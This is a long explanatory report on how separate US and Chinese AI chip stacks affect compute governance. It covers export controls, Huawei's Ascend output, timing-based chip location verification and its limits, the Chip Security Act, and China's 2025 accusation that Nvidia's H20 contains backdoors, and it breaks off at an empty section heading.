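# How separate US and Chinese AI stacks affect compute governance and international safety agreements

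## What are the two AI stacks, and why does compute matter for governing AI?

An AI stack is the set of layers behind an AI system: the chips that do the computation, the software that drives them, the data centres and cloud services that house them, the models trained there, and the applications people use. For most of the past decade, nearly everyone used the same stack, and American companies supplied its most important parts. Since 2022, the United States and China have been moving towards separate stacks. This affects AI governance because many proposals would regulate advanced AI through chips, whether domestically or by treaty, and that is easiest when everyone buys from the same few firms.

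### The layers and their suppliers

| Layer | US stack | Chinese stack |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC (Taiwan), with memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | SMIC, with memory from CXMT and from foreign stockpiles |
| Chip software | CUDA (Nvidia) | CANN and MindSpore (Huawei) |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei |
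| Models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, ByteDance |
| Applications | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini | Doubao, Qwen, DeepSeek |

Nvidia leads the chip layer by a wide margin. *Stack battles* (2026), from the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel, puts Nvidia's share at roughly half of the world's installed AI chips and as much as two thirds of installed computing capacity. Huawei, which makes the Ascend chips, is the most credible foreign challenger. The research group Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030.

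Software keeps customers with a chipmaker as much as speed does. Most AI developers write in PyTorch, an open-source framework, and on Nvidia hardware PyTorch passes their instructions to CUDA, Nvidia's own platform. The more developers use CUDA, the more ready-made, well-tuned code exists for it, and the harder it becomes to switch to other chips. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is newer, and Chinese developers still find it hard to use. To make switching easier, Huawei has built an adapter that lets ordinary PyTorch code run on its Ascend chips. It also supports ONNX, an open format for moving models between platforms, so that models trained on other hardware can run on Huawei's, according to ChinaTalk's *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?*.

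### How the split came about

In October 2022 the United States introduced export controls on advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, to limit China's use of the chips for advanced AI and military purposes. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. A revision in autumn 2023 restricted those chips too, and Nvidia then released the H20, which performs far fewer calculations per second. *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that a licence requirement from the same period also covers sales to any company headquartered in China, even if the company takes delivery in another country.

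Washington then stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July, shortly before Chinese officials questioned Nvidia about alleged backdoors in the chip. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, formalized this change on 15 January in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS had previously presumed that it would deny such exports to China, but it now reviews applications for chips up to roughly the H200's level case by case. A seller may ship to China no more than half as many chips as it ships to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before export.

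Beijing, which supports domestic chips with subsidies, cheap energy and procurement preferences, also restricted H200 imports. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November 2026 awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, which draws on Reuters reporting.

Washington tightened its controls again on 16 November, when BIS released a rule aimed at data centres outside China that rent advanced computing to Chinese companies. The rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025 that BIS had announced in May 2025 it would not enforce, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company no longer ships to China any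 chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of Hopper chips there in the preceding quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

### A partial separation

The two stacks still overlap at nearly every layer. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, which found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million Ascend units. About 510,000 of these depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that fast AI chips need, though Epoch describes its smuggling figures as highly speculative. Only about 240,000 use the Chinese-made equivalent, and the rest use a slower type. In software, Nvidia and Huawei both belong to the group of companies that governs PyTorch,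 and DeepSeek engineers its models to run on either company's chips.

Chinese laboratories still want American hardware. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reported that the leading ones have continued to build their flagship models on it, often using data centres in places like Malaysia and Indonesia. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated in October 2026 that overseas rental could supply about a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. That estimate predates the November rule, which may shrink the share considerably. The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China’s AI chip industry away from GPUs* reported that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had effectively collapsed to zero, which is hard to reconcile with $2.4 billion in sales in one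 quarter.

A frontier model trained mainly on Chinese chips would be better evidence of a full split. DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. People familiar with the matter told the Hindustan Times that DeepSeek has been training its next flagship, V5, on Ascend. The result will be a better test of the Chinese stack's independence than chip specifications are.

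### Why compute became a handle for governance

Compute, or computing power, is one of three technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is the easiest of the three to govern because it is physical and has four useful properties.

Compute is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a large data centre. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the size class used to train GPT-4 existed in 2023. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. The US government, for example, tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Compute is quantifiable because chips have known speeds and inspectors can count them. Finally,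 few firms make it. When the paper appeared, Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines TSMC relies on.

Governing AI through compute has limits. Finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are computing, and some narrow but dangerous models need little compute. Sastry and colleagues also list decoupling among the risks of compute governance, because controls give excluded countries an incentive to build their own chip supply. China's chip programme since 2022 fits that warning, although Beijing was funding domestic chipmaking well before the controls.

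### Measuring compute

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second at its peak. If 10,000 of them run for thirty days at 40 per cent of that speed, they perform about 10²⁵ FLOP. Proposed international limits are near this total. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and their verification. Four of them cap training compute, at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

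Ascend and Nvidia chips do different amounts of work, so counting chips across the two stacks requires a common unit. Epoch AI calculates a chip's H100-equivalents by dividing its speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Huawei's Ascend 950DT performs about 1,000 trillion, so a thousand of them count as roughly 505 H100-equivalents. By this measure, Huawei's estimated production for 2026 is 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei's output is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. The unit leaves out memory, networking and software, and since Huawei's CANN software lags Nvidia's CUDA, Huawei's chips probably deliver less in practice than the figure suggests.

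### Three tasks for any compute-based agreement

A rule, its verification and its enforcement are separate. A rule might be "No training run above 10²⁵ FLOP without approval". Inspectors verify it by counting chips and checking records of how they are used. A government enforces it by cutting power to an offending data centre or stopping its chip deliveries. An agreement can have a rule without verification, or verification without enforcement. For example, inspectors may be able to detect every breach even though nobody has agreed on a penalty. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, analyse the technical means of verification and enforcement but leave open how parties should respond to a violation they detect.

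They start from the premise that an agreement must control computing capacity wherever there is enough of it to break the rules, and they derive three tasks from this.

One approach is to control new chips. Authorities track each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a monitored facility, deny transfers elsewhere by default, and halt production at any factory they cannot track. This depends on a supply chain with few key suppliers. TSMC dominates advanced packaging for leading AI chips, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make their high-bandwidth memory.

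Another task is to find existing chips that their owners have not declared. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is visible to satellites. A site with 100 fits in a twelve-metre container and has no distinctive appearance. A search could miss even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 if the owner tries to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this task to fail before the others as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for dangerous capabilities, though they acknowledge that their 10,000 figure rests on a single open-source analysis.

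The remaining task is to stop monitored chips from being misused. Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras watch the facility, instruments measure its power and network traffic, and verifiers rerun declared workloads to see whether the results match. As a last resort, the operator shuts the site down.

The tasks support one another. If authorities track every new chip, they need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins, but they will have to keep searching if new chips escape tracking.

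### One supplier, then two

Suppose a single company, answerable to one government, makes every AI chip in the world and has shipped a million of them. That company could help govern AI in three ways. Its sales records show where new chips are going. If governments declare 970,000 chips, inspectors know that at most 30,000 are missing, which limits the size of any hidden cluster. The company can also help prevent misuse by installing firmware that disables a chip unless an authority renews its licence.

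If a second manufacturer, in a country that does not share its records, makes perhaps 200,000 chips a year, the first company's records do not cover those chips and its firmware does not run on them. The ceiling of 30,000 missing chips no longer holds, because nobody outside that country knows the true total. The problem comes more from jurisdiction than from the number of firms, since US law applies to both Nvidia and its competitor AMD.

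Huawei is partly this second manufacturer. When its chips contained TSMC dies and Korean memory, governments outside China had some control over its production. That control was imperfect, since Epoch AI reports that Huawei obtained about $500 million of TSMC wafers through a shell company, and it weakens as Huawei turns to SMIC for processors and CXMT for memory. Koopmanschap and Barten think the global supply chain is unlikely to disperse in the coming years, and Huawei's share of under 4 per cent seems to support this. But for verification, the absolute number of chips matters more than the share. Production of 880,000 H100-equivalents would fill 88 sites of the size at which satellite detection starts to become unreliable, and even the 240,000 chips with Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory would fill 12.

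China's own supply chain is also concentrated. Huawei, SMIC and CXMT could know much of what there is to know about Ascend chips, as Nvidia, TSMC and the Korean memory makers do about US-designed chips, so Beijing could in principle track new chips and account for old ones within China. Each government would then have to decide whether to believe the other's count. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze how each country would check that the other is enforcing the rules on its own territory.

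## How does US chip tracking work, and which chips can it reach?

The US count of chips also has gaps. Nvidia knows which company bought a chip, and an export licence names a destination, but neither record is updated if the chip is resold. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress writes in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after their first export. Several US proposals would close this gap by requiring exporters to confirm repeatedly where their chips are. That could help BIS a good deal with smuggling, but it would help less with a US-China agreement, because the methods work only on chips whose designer is subject to US law.

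### How many chips go missing

*The Chip Security Act*, a defence of chip tracking by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, cites an estimate that smugglers moved 140,000 chips, worth $5–7 billion, to China in 2024. It gives no margin of error for the number of chips. The dollar range works out to about $36,000–50,000 per chip, so it seems to reflect uncertainty about prices more than about volumes.

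Individual cases give only a low minimum for the number of chips diverted. AI Frontiers cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company within six months. In March 2026 the US Justice Department accused three people of plotting to send 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. That is about $283,000 per chip, which is closer to the price of a whole server, so a total based on such reports may be unreliable.

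According to the Argentine outlet Infobae, Nvidia told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that the chip diversion found by authorities and the press was insignificant compared with the capacity China already has. But the amount found is a poor guide to the total amount diverted, and diverted chips could matter to inspectors even if they hardly affect Nvidia's sales. If the 140,000 figure is roughly right and the chips are of H100 class, they would fill 14 sites of the size at which satellite detection starts to become unreliable.

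### Timing a reply

Delay-based location verification, the method that has drawn the most technical attention, relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. It uses trusted servers, called landmarks, at known sites. A landmark sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that never leaves the chip. The landmark checks the signature to confirm that this particular chip replied, and measures how long the exchange took.

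Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Since the signal has to travel out and back, the chip can be no farther away than

maximum distance = 200 km per ms × (round-trip time ÷ 2).

Suppose an exporter has sold a chip to a data centre in southern Malaysia, and a landmark in Singapore sends the chip a signal and receives a reply within 6 milliseconds. The signal spent at most 3 milliseconds on each leg, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of Singapore, and no part of China is that close. If the buyer had moved the chip to Shenzhen, roughly 2,600 kilometres away, the reply would have taken at least 26 milliseconds, however much the buyer sped up the chip.

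The test can show that a chip is nearby but not that it is far away, because congestion or a roundabout route can also slow a reply. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), illustrates this with network measurements from a landmark server in Osaka. A signal from Tokyo took 4.665 milliseconds one way, which limits the distance to 933 kilometres and makes a location in China implausible. A signal from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 4,848 kilometres, although Shanghai is only about 1,400 kilometres from Osaka. From the second result, a regulator would know only that the chip could be in China and deserved a closer look.

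Indirect network routes cause many of these slow results. IAPS gives the example of a data packet from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 kilometres to cover a distance of about 7,500. A cautious regulator could base the calculation on the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, which no signal can exceed. The radius of the permitted circle would then grow by half, and IAPS's informal trials suggest that more than 50 per cent of chips whose owners report their location honestly might fail the location check.

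An unsigned design paper with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes how to reduce these errors. The landmarks first measure delays among themselves to establish how delay relates to distance in each region. Several landmarks then ping the chip, typically 20 times each, and keep the fastest result, since congestion can only add time. The operator repeats this over hours or days and flags a chip only if the suspicious readings persist. The paper cites research that located machines to within 100 kilometres, using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States. That is accurate enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not always to tell which side of a border a nearby chip is on.

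Most of what the method needs already exists. Recent Nvidia chips can perform attestation (producing a signed statement of their identity), and developers have demonstrated the timing scheme on H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. IAPS thinks that a software update would probably be enough and that several dozen landmarks would cover the world well enough to combat smuggling. It estimates that setting up the system and running it for several years would cost under $1 million, about the price of 20 to 30 smuggled chips.

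The owner still has to cooperate, because a data centre's firewall normally blocks outside pings and a chip that is switched off or disconnected cannot respond. An owner with enough skill and money could also interfere with the network, the landmarks or the hardware. IAPS accepts that a sophisticated adversary could probably get around the system. It expects timing checks to deter companies that fear exposure, but to be less effective against a state that does not mind being caught. This matters because treaty verification usually involves states.

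### Inspections and declarations

A government can also inspect chips in person. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) compares this with other options BIS could put in place within about a year. On-site inspection is effective but slow and expensive, so Avellar would reserve it for high-risk exports. A video inspection, in which an auditor directs someone with a camera around the site, costs less but is easier to stage, and AI-generated video adds to that risk. Timed signals give nearly continuous information at low cost once a chip is running, but reveal little while it sits in a crate or warehouse. Avellar suggests using timed signals as a first filter and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

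Sites can also be staged for in-person visits. In one case described by the Washington Examiner, defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse to deceive export officials. Staff numbers also limit inspections. According to Avellar, BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, and even the $450 million that the Trump administration requested for fiscal year 2027 would not fully cover the shortfall. Accredited private auditors could take on some of the work, but no accreditation system exists yet.

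The cheapest option for the government is a declaration, in which a company certifies that it still holds its chips. This suits an American cloud provider that runs its own data centre in, say, Japan, and faces penalties at home for lying. It also suits air-gapped sites, whose computers have no outside connection and so cannot respond to a landmark. A declaration is reliable only if the company keeps accurate records and reports them honestly. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), a repost of other outlets' reporting, relays a Bloomberg finding about Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company under US criminal investigation. Nvidia's disclosures to the government reportedly understated its sales to Megaspeed by about 50,000 chips. Megaspeed says it complies with export law. Even if the gap has an innocent explanation, BIS could not have found it from the declarations alone.

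### Locating a chip and controlling it

None of these methods stops a chip from working. If a landmark shows that a chip has left Malaysia, someone still has to investigate and penalise the seller, and by then the chip may be out of reach. Some proposals would therefore build enforcement into the hardware.

Licensing is the most discussed of these. The chip accepts a signed licence from an authority, valid for a set period or amount of computation, and stops or slows down when the licence runs out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes one design that spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block independently checks the licence and counts down an allowance as the chip works. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about half a per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. Another design puts a single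 guard processor in a tamper-proof case, between the AI chip and everything it communicates with. This design is easier to protect, but nobody has published how much it would reduce performance.

A milder approach limits what the chip can do. The designer can restrict which other chips it connects to, or slow those connections, so that it remains useful on its own but cannot join a large training cluster. The strictest approach is to disable the chip. With region locking, the chip shuts down when it cannot verify that it is in a permitted place, much as some printers reject cartridges bought in another country. Region locking would make errors in timed verification far more serious. Misreading a slow reply would shut down a customer's servers, rather than just prompting an unnecessary phone call from an official, as it does under a tracking system.

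These functions are at very different stages of development. Avellar considers timed location feasible within about a year. Ansari says on-chip metering, which a licence based on computation would need, still requires research and development, and ranks enforcement built into hardware among the least mature mechanisms. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but engineers designed them for debugging, and software can access them too easily for a regulator to rely on them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that the controlled chips would take another four years to spread widely. On that estimate, if development started now, the chips would be in wide use some time between 2032 and 2035.

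### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, the main US bill on chip tracking, requires only location tracking. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025, with Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, as a cosponsor. Foster had planned a broader bill, which he told Reuters that year would have regulators both track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from booting. Under the act, throttling and similar measures would have to wait for a feasibility study, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

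The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, by a vote of 42–0 according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the bill had gained urgency a week earlier, when prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said in its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that exporters need confidence that their chips will not reach the Chinese military.

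Under the committee's text, the Commerce Department has one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The mechanism must show reliably whether someone has diverted the chip to a country of concern, "to the maximum extent practicable". It can be almost anything that does so. An earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists four kinds:

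- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic certifications by a US-headquartered company that keeps secure control of the chips
- timed signals to a trusted landmark server
- any other method that the Commerce Secretary finds can verify location with significant confidence

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the March text still leaves the choice to Commerce. The act is widely described as a chip-tracking mandate, but it could therefore operate for years through audits and signed statements, with no timed signal. Rehman, who writes as a layperson, also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner would have time to prepare.

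The Act's deadlines are long. Within a year of enactment, Commerce must also issue a rule requiring companies to report when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when there are signs of tampering. Commerce has two years from enactment to assess stronger mechanisms, and may require them up to two years after that. If the Act became law in December 2026, the first requirements could arrive as late as December 2027 and the stronger ones as late as December 2030. The original bill gave Commerce 180 days for the first step. The March text makes a central register of each chip's location and user optional, although the register would be the most useful part for any later agreement because an inspector could check a country's declaration against it.

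As of 4 December 2026, Congress was close to enacting the bill but had not yet done so. By November, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included it, along with two other measures on chips and chipmaking equipment. The Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg that on 3 December Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, gave the last approval needed to attach the measures to the final defence package. Both chambers still had to pass that package, but they have passed an annual defence bill every year for half a century.

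### Industry's objections and the replies

The chip industry mainly argued that tracking might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements new, untested and potentially unfeasible, according to Infobae. Nvidia had told congressional staff in 2025 that locating chips would take entirely new technology and would be easy to spoof, according to a Semafor report relayed by Freedom Bunker.

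But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that of course they could track chips, though they "never put anything in writing", according to Infobae. Nvidia did not confirm this. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling location software "technically feasible to develop", and The Decoder's *Lawmakers in the US support mandatory tracking of AI chip exports* reports that Google already uses similar systems. The technology seems to work, but nobody appears to have shown how well it works across millions of chips whose owners may be trying to evade it. Trade associations want it validated at global scale before any mandate. The Action Fund replies that companies can't validate the technology at that scale if they refuse to deploy it.

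Security is a more serious concern. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which opposed the bill as introduced, warns that an attacker who found a flaw in the tracking software could learn where sensitive systems are, because the US government and its allies use the same chips. It also fears that a tool for locating chips would become a tool for disabling them. It cites the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in access for the US government. A researcher found a major flaw in that chip in 1994, a year after its launch. Supporters reply that location software would run separately from the customer's work and could not read or halt it, and that companies would keep the location data unless they had a violation to report.

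Under the 2025 draft of the bill, nothing in the Act directs the Commerce Secretary to require a kill switch. The Action Fund overstates this when it says the bill forbids kill switches, because a secretary could still try to require one under some other legal authority.

Supporters have a weaker answer to the Center's point that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A chip in Singapore might belong to a Google data centre or to a shell company training a model for a Chinese client, and it would send the same reply in either case. Identifying the user requires know-your-customer checks, and rented computing needs separate rules.

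Opponents also expect tracking to push foreign buyers toward Chinese suppliers. Supporters expect it to help American sales, because a government that can check where chips are has less reason to restrict exports to whole regions. For now the supporters have the better case, since Huawei can barely supply China. If the US and Chinese stacks separate further and Huawei's Ascend chips become available in quantity, buyers who dislike tracking could buy those instead.

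### What Nvidia now requires

Nvidia has since adopted part of what its trade association opposed. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Nvidia told Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it would help against smuggling, according to Infobae. On 30 November 2026, days before its chief executive Jensen Huang testified in Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI to use the software. It will verify which chips these providers have and where the chips are, for Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia also said it would check customers' sites after delivery.

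The tool covers more than 100,000 graphics processors so far. Even if each equalled five H100s, that would be about 2 per cent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026 alone. The requirement is Nvidia's own policy, so Nvidia decides which customers it applies to and could drop it, whereas the Chip Security Act would place a legal duty on exporters. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that the Act would require chipmakers to notify the government when they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users, and that Nvidia's announcement could help address some of lawmakers' concerns.

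### Which chips are within reach

If Congress passes the Act and Commerce chooses timed signals, coverage would still depend on who designed a chip, when it left the United States and where it is now.

| Chips | What US tracking could show |
|---|---|
| US-designed, exported after the rule takes effect | Location, while the chip is connected |
| US-designed, exported earlier | Location, if the owner installs the software |
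| US-designed, already smuggled into China | Very little, since the holder has no reason to answer |
| US-designed, rented abroad to a Chinese company | Location of the chip, but not the user |
| US-designed, used in the United States | Nothing under the Act, which covers exports |
| Huawei Ascend and other Chinese-designed chips | Nothing |

The fifth row would matter in any negotiation, because China would want to count chips in Virginia and Texas as much as the United States would want to count chips in China. A fuller split between the US and Chinese AI stacks would enlarge the category in the last row.

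US law gives Washington no direct way to put a tracking mechanism on Huawei's Ascend chips, because Huawei ships them from Chinese factories to Chinese data centres without seeking US approval.

The timing method depends on a secret key that exists only inside one particular chip. Nvidia vouches for this on its own chips, since it controls the keys and the firmware, the built-in software that runs the chip. If Huawei volunteered its Ascend chips for tracking, it would have to vouch for their keys itself. Even if a landmark timed the reply perfectly, the Americans would still be relying on Huawei's word about what had replied. Anyone who doubted Huawei's count of its chips would have the same reason to doubt its keys. The unsigned design paper therefore excludes China's domestically produced hardware. Beijing has a similar problem with American chips, as its questions to Nvidia about alleged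 backdoors showed. Monitoring devices outside the chip might avoid the difficulty, but both governments would have to trust those devices.

### The guidance against Ascend chips

The US can restrict the use of Huawei's chips indirectly. In May 2025 BIS warned companies worldwide about using advanced Chinese AI chips, including the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. US export law claims authority over some foreign-made goods made with American software or equipment. BIS reasoned that the Ascend chips probably fell under this rule and that nobody had obtained the necessary permission, so companies using them risked fines, loss of export rights or criminal charges. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. issues worldwide crackdown on using Huawei Ascend chips* quotes passages saying only that the chips "likely" involved American technology and that their production "likely" involved violations, though it presents the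 warning as a worldwide ban. The original Ascend 910 is exempt because Huawei bought it legally from TSMC in 2019 and 2020.

The guidance has the most force outside China, on companies with something to lose in the United States. A cloud provider in the Gulf or Southeast Asia that wants Nvidia's chips has good reason to avoid Huawei's. G42, an Emirati AI company that once relied on Huawei hardware, later cut its ties with Huawei and partnered with the American chipmaker Cerebras, though Tom's Hardware does not attribute the change to the guidance. The guidance has little force inside China, as DeepSeek's reported use of Huawei's Ascend chips for its next flagship model suggests.

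The guidance's effect abroad is hard to judge because Huawei has had few chips to export anyway. The effect will become clearer if Huawei's production outgrows Chinese demand. By then the legal argument may also be weaker, since it depends on American technology in the chips' design and manufacture, which Huawei is working to replace by funding Chinese makers of chip equipment. The guidance also gives Washington no information about where Ascend chips are and, if anything, gives foreign buyers a reason not to disclose that they have them.

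The July 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act anticipates that rival chips could undermine its tracking rules. It requires the Commerce Secretary to compare foreign AI chips with American ones every year, and lets the secretary extend US export law to foreign-made chips. If that fails and enough foreign chips reach the market to defeat the Act's purpose, the secretary may waive the tracking requirements altogether, with seven days' notice to Congress. Strong enough sales of Ascend chips abroad could therefore lead the secretary to drop the tracking requirements for Nvidia chips.

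## Why did China accuse Nvidia's H20 chip of tracking and backdoors?

Chinese officials followed the American debate about chip tracking and used it against Nvidia in July 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet and data regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, meaning hidden ways for an outsider to access or control it. The United States had no tracking rule in force at the time, so the CAC was reacting to controls that Washington might later require.

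### From approval to summons

Nvidia had sold the H20, its slowed-down chip for the Chinese market, since late 2023. The chip's fast memory suits inference, or running a trained model to answer users. Biden administration officials estimated that losing the H20 would make inference on advanced models three to six times more expensive for Chinese companies, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025). The Trump administration banned the chip in April 2025 and lifted the ban in July, after which Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from the chip.

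Chinese warnings began almost at once. In July the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency, warned the public that manufacturers could use backdoors in foreign chips and devices to control them remotely. It suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems. Schneider and Zhang, in *H20 Hate From Official China*, date this warning to 15 July, while Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) gives the date as 21 July. The CAC summoned Nvidia on 31 July.

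The CAC told Nvidia to explain the "security risks from vulnerabilities and backdoors" in H20s sold in China and to submit supporting material. It cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Geopolitechs explains that each law has an article that lets officials summon a company when they find a significant risk and order it to fix the problem. The summons itself carried no penalty, and the fines that might have followed were at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), a small sum for a company that had made $17 billion in sales in China in its previous financial year.

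A formal cybersecurity review was the greater threat, but the CAC had not opened one. In 2023 the CAC reviewed the American memory maker Micron and failed it within two months. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's chips from their supply chains, and many other Chinese companies became wary of buying them.

### What the accusation rested on

The CAC gave two grounds in its statement. It said that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's "tracking and positioning" and "remote shutdown" technologies were mature. The CAC did not name the experts or describe any test of an H20.

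CGTN's *Nvidia summoned by China's cyberspace watchdog over security risks* (2025), a Chinese state media report, may indicate which experts the CAC was citing. It mentions the CAC's claims alongside Senator Cotton's Chip Security Act and a remark by Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips. Foster said in May that the technology to track chips was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's products. Independent experts agreed, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025).

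If Foster was the source, the CAC exaggerated what he said. His remark was about location, and he did not describe shutdown technology as mature. He said his other goal, blocking unlicensed chips from booting, was technically harder and that it was time to begin discussing it with chipmakers. The CAC had better support for its claims about American intentions. The White House's AI Action Plan, published the week before the summons, recommended using "new and existing location verification features" to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern.

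### Nvidia's denial and the state media campaign

Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. In a longer follow-up post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, aimed at Washington as much as at Beijing, the company argued that hidden controls would be "a gift to hackers" and would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". It distinguished optional software that a customer chooses to run, such as performance monitoring, from a switch built into the chip that the customer cannot remove. The post states Nvidia's position but includes no independent test results, so it is not evidence about the hardware.

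On 1 August a commentator at the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, demanded "convincing security proofs" from Nvidia in a post titled "Nvidia, how can I trust you?". The post, which had a chatty tone and included a video, appeared on one of the paper's social media accounts. International media widely reported it as a *People's Daily* article, but the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, found that it had never appeared in print. The viral post let officials put pressure on Nvidia without committing themselves as far as a newspaper editorial would have, since an editorial signals the leadership's settled view.

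Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, published a more technical attack on the weekend of 9–10 August. Its writers suggested that a backdoor could sit in the hardware, for instance as a shutdown triggered by certain physical conditions, or in the bootloader, the program that starts the chip. They also suggested that CUDA updates could introduce secret vulnerabilities. These were possible mechanisms, and Schneider and Zhang report no instance of anyone finding a backdoor.

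The same article also called the H20 outdated and wasteful. It put the chip's efficiency at 0.37 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with 0.5 to 1.0 for other advanced chips. That efficiency has no bearing on security, and it is low partly because Nvidia had cut the chip's speed to comply with US export rules.

### The advice to buyers

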